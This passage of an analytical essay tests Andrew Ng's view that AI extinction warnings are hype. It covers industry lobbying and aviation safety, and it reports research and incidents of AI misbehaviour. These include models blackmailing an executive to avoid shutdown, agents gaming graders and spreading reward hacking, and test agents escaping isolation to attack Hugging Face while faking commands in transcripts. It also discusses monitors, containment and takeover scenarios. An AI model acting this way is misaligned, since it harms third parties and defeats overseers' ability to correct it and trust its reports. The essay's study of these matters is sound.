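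A purely commercial explanation also doesn't fit well with the history of the idea. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI. Müller and Bostrom were already surveying experts about superintelligence in 2012. Hardly anyone then had a product to promote with such warnings. Fear did help OpenAI raise money from the start, since its first donors, including Musk, gave partly because they were afraid of what Google might build. Ng could cite this as evidence of a commercial tactic, but the founders seem to have shared the fear that persuaded those donors.

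A person can sincerely warn about extinction without being an expert on it. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. Delangue has a commercial interest in the debate, because his company depends on people being free to publish models.

### What the companies asked legislators for

Ng's charge about regulation is the easiest to test, because companies have to take positions on actual bills. His best evidence comes from May 2023, when Altman asked a Senate committee for a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability. Ng says large companies want licensing, since it is expensive for newcomers and lets officials stop someone from publishing a model.

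By November 2023, many in the industry suspected that the warnings were a commercial tactic. President Biden had signed an executive order that singled out models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and critics complained that such limits would protect the leading companies. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* countered that not every safety rule amounts to regulatory capture and that some smaller challengers also wanted the government to step in. Most of the large American labs, including Meta, had just signed a non-binding agreement to let governments test their models before release.

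The positions they took on binding laws were quite different:

| Measure | For | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Musk; Anthropic, hesitantly, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI, Meta, industry associations | Newsom signed it |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, Congress, 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Anthropic | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |

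SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, follow it and be able to shut the model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them over a disaster, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Hardly any start-up would have come under the bill, so it would have suited a large company that wanted rules to burden only competitors of its own size. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it anyway, and OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government.

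Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, got many of them, and then wrote to Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of the leading labs, many of them against their own employer's position. Ng opposed it, as did OpenAI and Google.

His worry about open-weight models had some basis. A developer might have been sued over what strangers did with a model it had given away, though amendments narrowed that risk. But Meta had more to fear from this than any other company. If OpenAI had been trying to use safety law against free competitors, this was a chance to do so, but it lobbied on the same side as Meta.

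SB 53 was a milder replacement. It makes large developers publish their safety policies, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had joined federal or European safety agreements as already compliant.

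Meanwhile the industry was trying to get rid of state AI laws altogether. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from these laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal officials. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times and asked for a national transparency rule instead. After the Senate rejected the ban, President Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House proposed its national framework in March 2026.

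The companies and their backers then funded opposing political groups in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light national rules for AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety law for frontier models and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political committees. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group supporting candidates who want stronger safeguards.

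For most of the industry, then, Hinton's reading of the companies' interests fits better than Ng's. Altman had reversed his position by May 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be "disastrous". Google and Meta rarely warned about extinction as companies, and they fought regulation as hard as anyone. The companies that were supposed to use fear to get protective legislation spent a great deal of money preventing it.

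Anthropic is the exception. It warns more than its rivals and also asks for regulation, so it fits Ng's theory best. In September 2026, Amodei called for all frontier AI developers to slow down. This would also suit a company near the front, because an agreed pace makes it harder for others to catch up. However, the laws Anthropic has supported exempt small companies and do not forbid open-weight models, and the company's own filing describes its political positions as a liability.

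Ng also has a point about free competitors, since at least one AI company has asked governments to keep out cheap rivals in the name of safety. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI called for bans on Chinese-made models that pose security risks, and it singled out DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that publishes its models for anyone to use. But the dangers OpenAI cited were stolen data and Chinese state influence, not extinction, and a few months later it published two open-weight models itself.

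### What Ng stands to gain

Ng's business interests fit his opinions at least as closely. The start-ups he backs through his company AI Fund save money when powerful models are free. DeepLearning.AI sells courses to people who want to work in AI, so it loses customers if students decide the work is immoral. He has also raised $100 million for LearnVector, a tutoring company, according to the newsletter The AI Corner. The newsletter advises readers to check who benefits from a frightening headline about AI, and the same question applies to reassuring headlines. Huang, who told a conference in October that extinction warnings were "cheap" and "made up", sells chips that a slowdown would leave unsold.

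Amazon appointed Ng to its board in April 2024, and by the end of that year it had committed $8 billion to Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has since agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. If frightening talk about AI raises Anthropic's value, Amazon profits from the tactic that Ng denounces, and he deserves some credit for denouncing it. But if the talk leads to a pause in AI development, Amazon loses growth from a very large customer, so an Amazon director has good reason to call the talk nonsense. Amazon was also one of the companies lobbying to override state AI laws.

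None of this shows that Ng is insincere. He was making light of killer robots in 2015, before he founded AI Fund or joined Amazon's board. Altman was likewise worrying about superintelligence before he co-founded OpenAI.

### How much a motive can show

Odds offer a way to work out how much a financial motive should weaken someone's testimony:

odds after a warning = odds before × P(warning, given danger) ÷ P(warning, given no danger)

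Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that AI is as dangerous as Hubinger believes. A company that profits from alarm might be 90% likely to warn her if the danger is real and 80% likely if it isn't, so its warning should raise her estimate only to about 1.1%. An employee who will lose money by speaking might be 40% likely to warn her if the danger is real and 4% likely if it isn't, so his warning should raise her estimate to about 9%. If Ng's charge is true, it can make a warning worthless as evidence, which would return her estimate to 1% but give her no reason to go lower.

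To lower someone's estimate of the risk, Ng would need to show that companies are less likely to warn of a danger when it is real than when it isn't. There is some support for this, since tobacco companies denied for decades that their product killed people, and a company that boasts that its product could be deadly may not believe it. But a commercial motive can't explain employees who give the same warnings against their own interests.

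The formula also discounts warnings from some honest people. If someone would fear AI whatever he saw inside a lab, his warning is no more informative than one from a company that would advertise the danger regardless. Coxon read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school, years before he worked at OpenAI, so some of his fear predates that job. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. His sincerity is well supported, but his warning was mostly a forecast about what competition would do, and people who have never worked at an AI lab can judge that too.

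Ng's best reply is that incentives can distort a debate even when everyone in it is honest. Imagine 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 expect a catastrophe. If each of those 50 gets ten times as much attention from journalists, donors and social media as each of the others, the public will hear 500 alarming statements for every 950 calm ones, and will conclude that a third of the field expects a catastrophe when the true share is 5%. Something like this happened in September, when a network of advocates, some with grants for this work, brought one frightened researcher more than 170 million views while less worried colleagues kept working.

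This is a better argument than the one Ng usually makes, and a good reason to distrust impressions of expert opinion formed on X. It is less persuasive against the surveys, which included researchers regardless of how well known they were. The argument also applies to reassuring claims about AI. Leading the Future, which promotes candidates who would regulate the industry lightly, has more than $100 million behind it, roughly 200 times the grant to Encode AI that troubled Sacks's supporters. Selection of this kind affects how often people hear a claim without changing the evidence for it. Anyone can examine RAND's two routes to extinction, or the record of what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, without first deciding whom to trust.

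## Can AI be made safe the way aircraft were?

Ng expects AI to become safe the way flying did. According to NDTV Profit, he said in New Delhi that people "can't control airplanes perfectly", but that engineers made them very safe by "finding problems, fixing them, and doing that over and over". He thinks AI developers are now going through the same process. In December 2023, he wrote on X that AI systems were already "quite safe" and would become "even safer" as research progressed. Thubron quotes the post in *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat*.

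This is a better argument than the one about motives, because anyone can check it. If Ng is right, faults will keep turning up in AI systems, most of them will do limited harm, and developers will learn enough from each to make the next system safer.

### How flying became safe

Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, measures the danger of flying as the chance that a passenger who boards a commercial flight will be killed. MIT News, in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, gives the worldwide figures that he and Jan Reig Torra calculated:

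| Period | Deaths per passenger boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by about 7% a year, halving every decade, and passengers in the last period were about 39 times safer than those in the first. Barnett suggests several causes, including collision-avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of the two American agencies that regulate aviation and investigate accidents.

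It also helped that most failures were survivable. The airlines' trade body, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025, and 43 of them killed nobody. The most common kinds included aircraft scraping their tails, having landing gear trouble and running off the runway. After such accidents, investigators can examine the aircraft and talk to the crew. Even a crash that kills everyone on board leaves wreckage and recordings, which can help engineers fix the fault in other aircraft of the same type before it causes another crash. An international treaty requires governments to investigate, and IATA collects the recommendations so that other countries can use them.

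Governments completed only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as the treaty requires. African governments completed 19%, and African airlines had the highest accident rate in 2025. But reports improve safety only if people act on them. The Commonwealth of Independent States, made up of Russia and several of its neighbours, had the best completion rate, 81%, and the second-highest accident rate.

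The record supports Ng's general point that a dangerous machine can be made very safe by patiently fixing its faults, even if control over it is imperfect. But the improvement took half a century and relied on outside investigators as well as the manufacturers' own engineers.

### GPT-4 and the pretend launch command

In 2023, Ng tried to get GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, "to kill us all", as he described in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (Ng, 2023). GPT-4 let users give it functions, which are commands the model can choose to use while working on a task. Ng gave it one that supposedly started a global thermonuclear war, then told it to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and pointed out that humans were the biggest cause of them. He tried many wordings, but GPT-4 never used the function. It chose other options, such as a publicity campaign about climate change.

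Ng took the result as support for his statement to the Senate that an AI was very unlikely to wipe people out by accident while pursuing an innocent but badly worded goal.

The experiment is decent evidence against one old fear, that a machine would take an instruction literally and kill everyone because nobody had told it not to. But it can't support a conclusion as broad as Ng's. He doesn't say how many attempts he made, and a small number of clean results rules out very little. If a model does something with probability *p* each time, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent attempts is:

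(1 − p)^n

If fifty attempts were all clean, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would take about 3,000 clean attempts to rule out a rate above 0.1%, the figure Ng gave the Senate for a leading system going rogue. Even then, the result would apply only to GPT-4 in that one scenario.

Starting a nuclear war is also about the most obvious wrong a model could commit, so it is a poor test of subtler misconduct. And GPT-4 could not have run a long, complicated operation in 2023, which makes its behavior weak evidence about agents that can work on a task for days.

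### Blackmail, grading and cheating

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, had a similar design but a very different result. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at an invented company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. In a more contrived scenario, most of the models cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life.

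These percentages don't measure how often AI systems will blackmail people at work, because the researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. They knew of no real case. But they also found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. This is a problem for Ng's comparison, because a wing's performance doesn't depend on whether it is being inspected.

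*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) investigates how training might cause this sort of behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader (often another computer program) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Good work usually scores well, so a model whose behaviour is aimed only at a high score is hard to tell from one whose behaviour is aimed at doing the task well.

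To separate them, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often. The run included no safety training, so the result doesn't describe the o3 that OpenAI sold. But it suggests that more reinforcement learning can make a model less likely to do what its users want, unless developers correct for it. In his 2023 letter, Ng credited a form of reinforcement learning that uses scores based on human ratings with making chatbots safe. Both can be true, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the grader rewards.

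Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the faulty test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass that test, which the instructions forbade.

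When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, so they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

Ng could fairly say that an engineer found this fault and could fix it by deleting a sentence. But few people would have guessed that such a harmless-looking sentence could increase cheating about sixfold. Once cheating had started, it was hard to contain. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and rejecting the cheat gave little protection. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Aircraft of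 the same type can share a design fault, but a crack in one aircraft's wing doesn't spread to another aircraft.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 something similar happened to a real company. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text and submit it as its answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both restrictions by misusing an internal service they needed for installing software.

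*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. The inquiry found that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent several days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their answers. They had read about the test online and expected the program to check their methods as well as their answers.

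Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. Cotra explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that most of them already had a way to get the answers and wanted information about the scoring program. About 1,200 agents joined the forbidden messaging, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and login credentials. None of this improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't check their methods.

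Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that the intrusion was "clearly unethical". Another stopped because nobody had authorised it to attack a real company, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted a message telling it to go. Cotra also saw agents volunteer for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but might help the group.

In late May, OpenAI staff saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but those who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how much the agents were communicating. They rebuilt the internal service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new message board by 8 July.

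Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise an alarm until 19 July, and its staff connected the two events the next day.

### Two readings of the same facts

OpenAI's own account gives good support to Ng's view that these were engineering problems. As Mitchell pointed out, the company had run the test without its usual safeguards. When it later restored the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also has a system that monitors the reasoning models write out as they work, but it was not running during the test. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the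 agents got into Hugging Face.

The test's design also made trouble more likely. It included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training models to report an impossible task or stop safely instead of trying increasingly risky methods. These are all ordinary remedies, and Ng is right that nobody needs a theory of machine malice to apply them.

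But a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when so many agents are running. Suppose one agent in ten would break out without the protections, and one in 1,000 with them. Among 1,200 agents, about one would still break out, and it could leave instructions for the others.

Amodei is more concerned about the agents' aims than about the missing protections. He describes them as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task and whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. He concedes that the incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable swarm with the same aims could have caused a catastrophe. He also rejects the idea that OpenAI was unusually careless, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

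Amodei and Ng mostly agree about what happened and disagree about which trend to follow. Ng expects developers to keep reducing the number of failures, while Amodei expects each failure to become more damaging as models improve. The harm to expect depends on both:

expected harm = number of failures × average damage per failure

If each year developers halved the number of failures but the average damage per failure tripled, total harm would still grow by 50% a year. Aviation never faced this problem on the same scale, because the number of people on a large airliner has changed little since the 1970s. Airlines could therefore concentrate on making accidents rarer.

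### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and responded much as Ng would have predicted. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also extended monitoring to all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

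OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes further changes. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models continually try to break out so that staff can find gaps in the containment. It uses several layers of protection in case one fails. A model must pass one safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before the public can use it.

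OpenAI has also begun to require safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. A central system called Control Room can stop a research job from generating output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that if Control Room breaks down, models in the research system stop producing output. Engineers in other dangerous industries also like equipment that goes into a safe state when it fails.

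Some of these repairs came after another failure. OpenAI spent August tightening the isolation of its research systems, but on 20 September a research model in training got through a gap in its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI responded at once. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

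Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become worse in two ways. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. One can read this as a success for Ng's process, since OpenAI found the fault and kept the product off the market. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. But it also shows that improvements in behaviour don't always carry over from one model to the next. Aircraft engineers who strengthen a part can specify it in the next design, whereas AI developers have to train a new model and then find out whether it still behaves as well as the old one.

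OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in an interview on WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that there was no "settled science" for developing AI safely and that all the companies were improvising. She put her worry about current systems at around 4 on a scale where 10 meant the world was about to end, but was more concerned about how fast the number should rise.

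### Investigators who need honest records

Air accident investigators rely on flight recorders, which don't try to mislead them. AI investigators rely on transcripts of what an agent wrote and did, but in about 7% of the transcripts that Cotra's team examined, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program, and the fakes the team found were fairly obvious. But people would rely on the same transcripts, and better fakes would have been harder to find. The investigators saw no agent succeed in altering old records, but they could not rule it out after 13 July.

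OpenAI limited the independent review to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents got into another of OpenAI's own systems between 13 and 19 July, and the public mostly has to rely on the company's account of that period. An aircraft manufacturer can't normally choose which part of an accident official investigators examine.

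METR wants something closer to the aviation model. It proposes letting outside investigators search a model's training data for similar incidents, and remove parts of the data and retrain the model to see which parts caused the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI took a step in this direction in November by giving METR and three other organisations access to some of its unreleased models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

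Holding companies responsible for their agents, as Ng wants, could discourage this kind of openness. California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A company that expects a lawsuit after every disclosure has a reason to disclose less. Aviation deals with this partly by having safety investigators look for causes and leave blame to the courts.

One advantage AI investigators have over plane crash investigators is that they can put the same model back in the same situation thousands of times, changing one thing at a time. OpenAI used this method to learn how much its usual protections would have helped. The agents had also left more than 70,000 messages and files on one message board, and many explained their reasons in plain language. If future models remain this easy to read, developers could learn from their failures much faster than airlines did.

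### When nobody is left to investigate

All of this assumes that people survive a failure and remain in charge afterwards. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at MIRI, argue that this won't be true of superintelligence. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that developers can study AI safely only while it is too weak to overpower humanity. If developers eventually build a system that could overpower humanity, the methods they developed on weaker systems would have to work the first time, because nobody would be able to correct a failure.

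Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test its parts on the ground for years, but they can't reach it after launch, and space agencies have lost probes to faults that a mechanic could have fixed on Earth. Unlike a probe, a capable AI might also change its behaviour because it has left the laboratory, if it had behaved well only because it had no chance of escaping. Developers can test for this by staging an opportunity to escape, but Claude Opus 4's results suggest that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on whether it takes the situation to be real.

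The usual reply is that smaller failures will come first. Before anyone builds a system that could defeat humanity, companies will build many that could defeat a security team, and some of those will misbehave clumsily enough to get caught. Carlsmith expected this in 2021. The attack on Hugging Face is a good example. It was ambitious and badly hidden, killed nobody, and exposed many problems for OpenAI to fix.

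The aircraft precedent is more reassuring the more warnings people get and the more they learn from each. Suppose, with invented figures, that each incident gives developers a 30% chance of finding and fixing the underlying fault. The chance that the fault remains is 0.7², or 49%, after two incidents and 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, after ten. This assumes the chances are independent. If developers miss the fault because the system is good at hiding it, they might learn little more from ten incidents than from two.

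Cotra doubts that there will be many more clear warnings. She was surprised to find over 1,000 agents cooperating for days. Six months earlier, the publicly known cases had mostly involved a single agent altering a test or looking up an answer. At the end of August she wrote that within six months AI agents would probably be capable of setting up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keeping it running. Such an operation might recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. If the company handed more of its work to those models, it could eventually lose control of its AI development, and governments might by then depend on the same models.

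Cotra's six-month forecast about capability is specific enough to be tested at the end of February 2027. The later stages are more speculative. Agents would have to cooperate far more reliably than they did in July, when some interfered with one another's work and others refused to help. But Cotra thinks those agents could easily have been sneakier if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scoring program.

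The events of 2026 support the reply to Yudkowsky and Soares on one important point, since serious misbehaviour did appear in systems that people could still switch off. It remains uncertain whether the lessons will apply to much more capable systems. Developers who correct every misdeed they detect may teach a model to behave well or to avoid detection, and for a while the two would look alike. OpenAI also had a warning in late May and failed to act on it, so even obvious signs don't help if the staff who see them don't pass them on.

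Amodei's proposal to slow down relies on the same learning process Ng describes. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying that year's models to prevent later misalignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He considers current models a "gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, and thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger. Unlike Ng, he doubts developers will have that time unless they choose to slow down.

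### An engineering problem can still be deadly

Calling something an engineering problem describes the work needed to solve it, not how likely the work is to succeed or what happens if it fails. Making a dam hold is an engineering problem, for example, but the town below it will flood if the engineers get it wrong.

Marks does the kind of work Ng wants and still takes the danger of extinction seriously. Nolan reports that in his September warning, Marks cited models from several developers that had broken out of secure tests and into real companies. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that more powerful models tend to follow their users' intentions better. Nolan adds that when such models do depart from those intentions, the consequences can be more severe.

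To conclude that extinction warnings are "science fiction" because AI safety is an "engineering problem", Ng would have to show that developers will learn to control AI before a failure becomes impossible to recover from. He can't show this from the history of aviation, because no plane crash threatened the survival of the people who had to learn from it.

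## Is superintelligence too far off to worry about?

Developers can learn from failures only if they have time, and Ng thinks they have plenty. He expects AGI to take decades, and superintelligence would presumably take at least as long.

### "Decades away or longer"

In autumn 2025, an 18-year-old preparing for college wrote to Ng, worried that by the time he graduated, AI would have left him nothing useful to do. Ng replied that there would be plenty of work for decades. He described the exchange in The Batch (2025) on 12 November and wrote that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can is "still decades away or longer".

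His main reason was that AI's competence is narrow. He found it both "amazingly intelligent" and "incredibly dumb". He would not trust a leading language model on its own to prioritise his calendar, screen résumés or choose his lunch. One of his teams had built a decent résumé screener, but only after a lot of customisation. He added that developers have only a few inefficient tools for teaching a system a particular job through feedback and repetition, the way a new employee learns.

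That month he gave another reason in an NBC News interview, *An AI pioneer says the technology is 'limited' and won't replace humans*. Training recipes were so complex, and people did so much of the work by hand, that he saw "no way" for this approach alone to lead to AGI. He said that preparing the data and training a chatbot to know a language takes far more work than most people realise.

QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026) shows that he held the same view in March. He expected the industry's next phase to come from agents that automate business processes rather than from human-level AI. Another copy of the article, Briefly's *Andrew Ng says AGI is decades away*, reports his forecast alongside a PwC survey of 4,454 chief executives, 56% of whom had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI in the past year. Ng has also proposed a "Turing-AGI test", which would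 require an AI to match a skilled person at several days of ordinary computer work. He does not appear to have given a newer date for AGI.

Slow adoption is the weakest of these reasons. It shows that most companies haven't worked out how to profit from AI, which is little evidence of how capable AI will become. An AI company can also use its own models to build better ones while insurers and hospitals are still running pilot projects.

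### What a year changed

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, followed in November.

Progress in software has been almost as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* measures tasks by how long they would take a person. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks. That length has been doubling roughly every four months, or eightfold a year. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, can do 87-hour tasks, a figure converted from its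 jump in general benchmark scores. In separate Anthropic tests, Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours.

Anthropic describes these as tasks the models do "reliably", which overstates the result, since the usual measure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That success rate is excellent for a mathematician who can check each attempt by computer and discard the failures, but much too low for someone who wants an assistant to run his calendar.

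Ng's complaint that AI is narrow has therefore held up better than one might expect. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's newest flagship model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. A model like that isn't AGI by Ng's definition.

Even if Ng is right that AGI is decades away, AI could cause serious trouble sooner, because the narrow range of things it does well includes dangerous skills. AI is strongest at work in text and code that a computer can check, which includes much of hacking and a good deal of AI research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were not AGI.

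### How AI could speed up its own development

To build a better model, researchers think of an idea, write code to test it, run the test on many chips and study the results. Whatever works goes into the next model. An AI system that helps with any of these steps makes the next model arrive sooner, and if that model is better at helping, the one after it arrives sooner still. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines recursive self-improvement strictly, as AI designing and building its successor with no human involvement. But AI can start to speed up its own development long before that, while people are still in charge.

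A loop of this kind doesn't have to run away, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose that every time AI doubles in capability, research goes *s* times as fast, but the next doubling needs *d* times as much research. Then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × d ÷ s

Suppose the last doubling took 12 months. If *s* is 2 and *d* is 1.5, the next three take 9, about 7 and about 5 months. If *s* is 1.5 and *d* is 2, the next two take 16 and about 21 months. AI is helping to improve itself in both cases, but in the second its progress slows. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones well.

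Some of the work may also resist automation. A researcher who can write code instantly still has to wait for the chips to finish an experiment. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole process speeds up by:

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

Even if AI did 80% of the work instantly, research would be only five times as fast, because the other 20% would take as long as before.

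Recursive self-improvement could shorten the time each generation of AI stays in use before a more capable one replaces it, and Ng's confidence in finding and fixing faults depends on how long that time is. It could also weaken his argument that AGI is far off because training AI takes so much manual work. That argument assumes people will keep doing the work, and AI companies are trying hard to automate it.

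### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started comes from a report published on 5 November 2026 by METR, a non-profit that spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the findings at length. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

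METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration but stressed that this figure was very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Anthropic's staff thought the effect was much larger. Those using its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers little weight, with good reason. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes METR's own 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks that were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. In May, METR (2026)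 had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing.

Still, the staff's figure and METR's could be consistent. If AI made half the work of building a model 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the other half, the formula above would give an overall speed-up of about 1.8 times.

METR's finding has other weaknesses. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before the report was published. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic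 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He also noted METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

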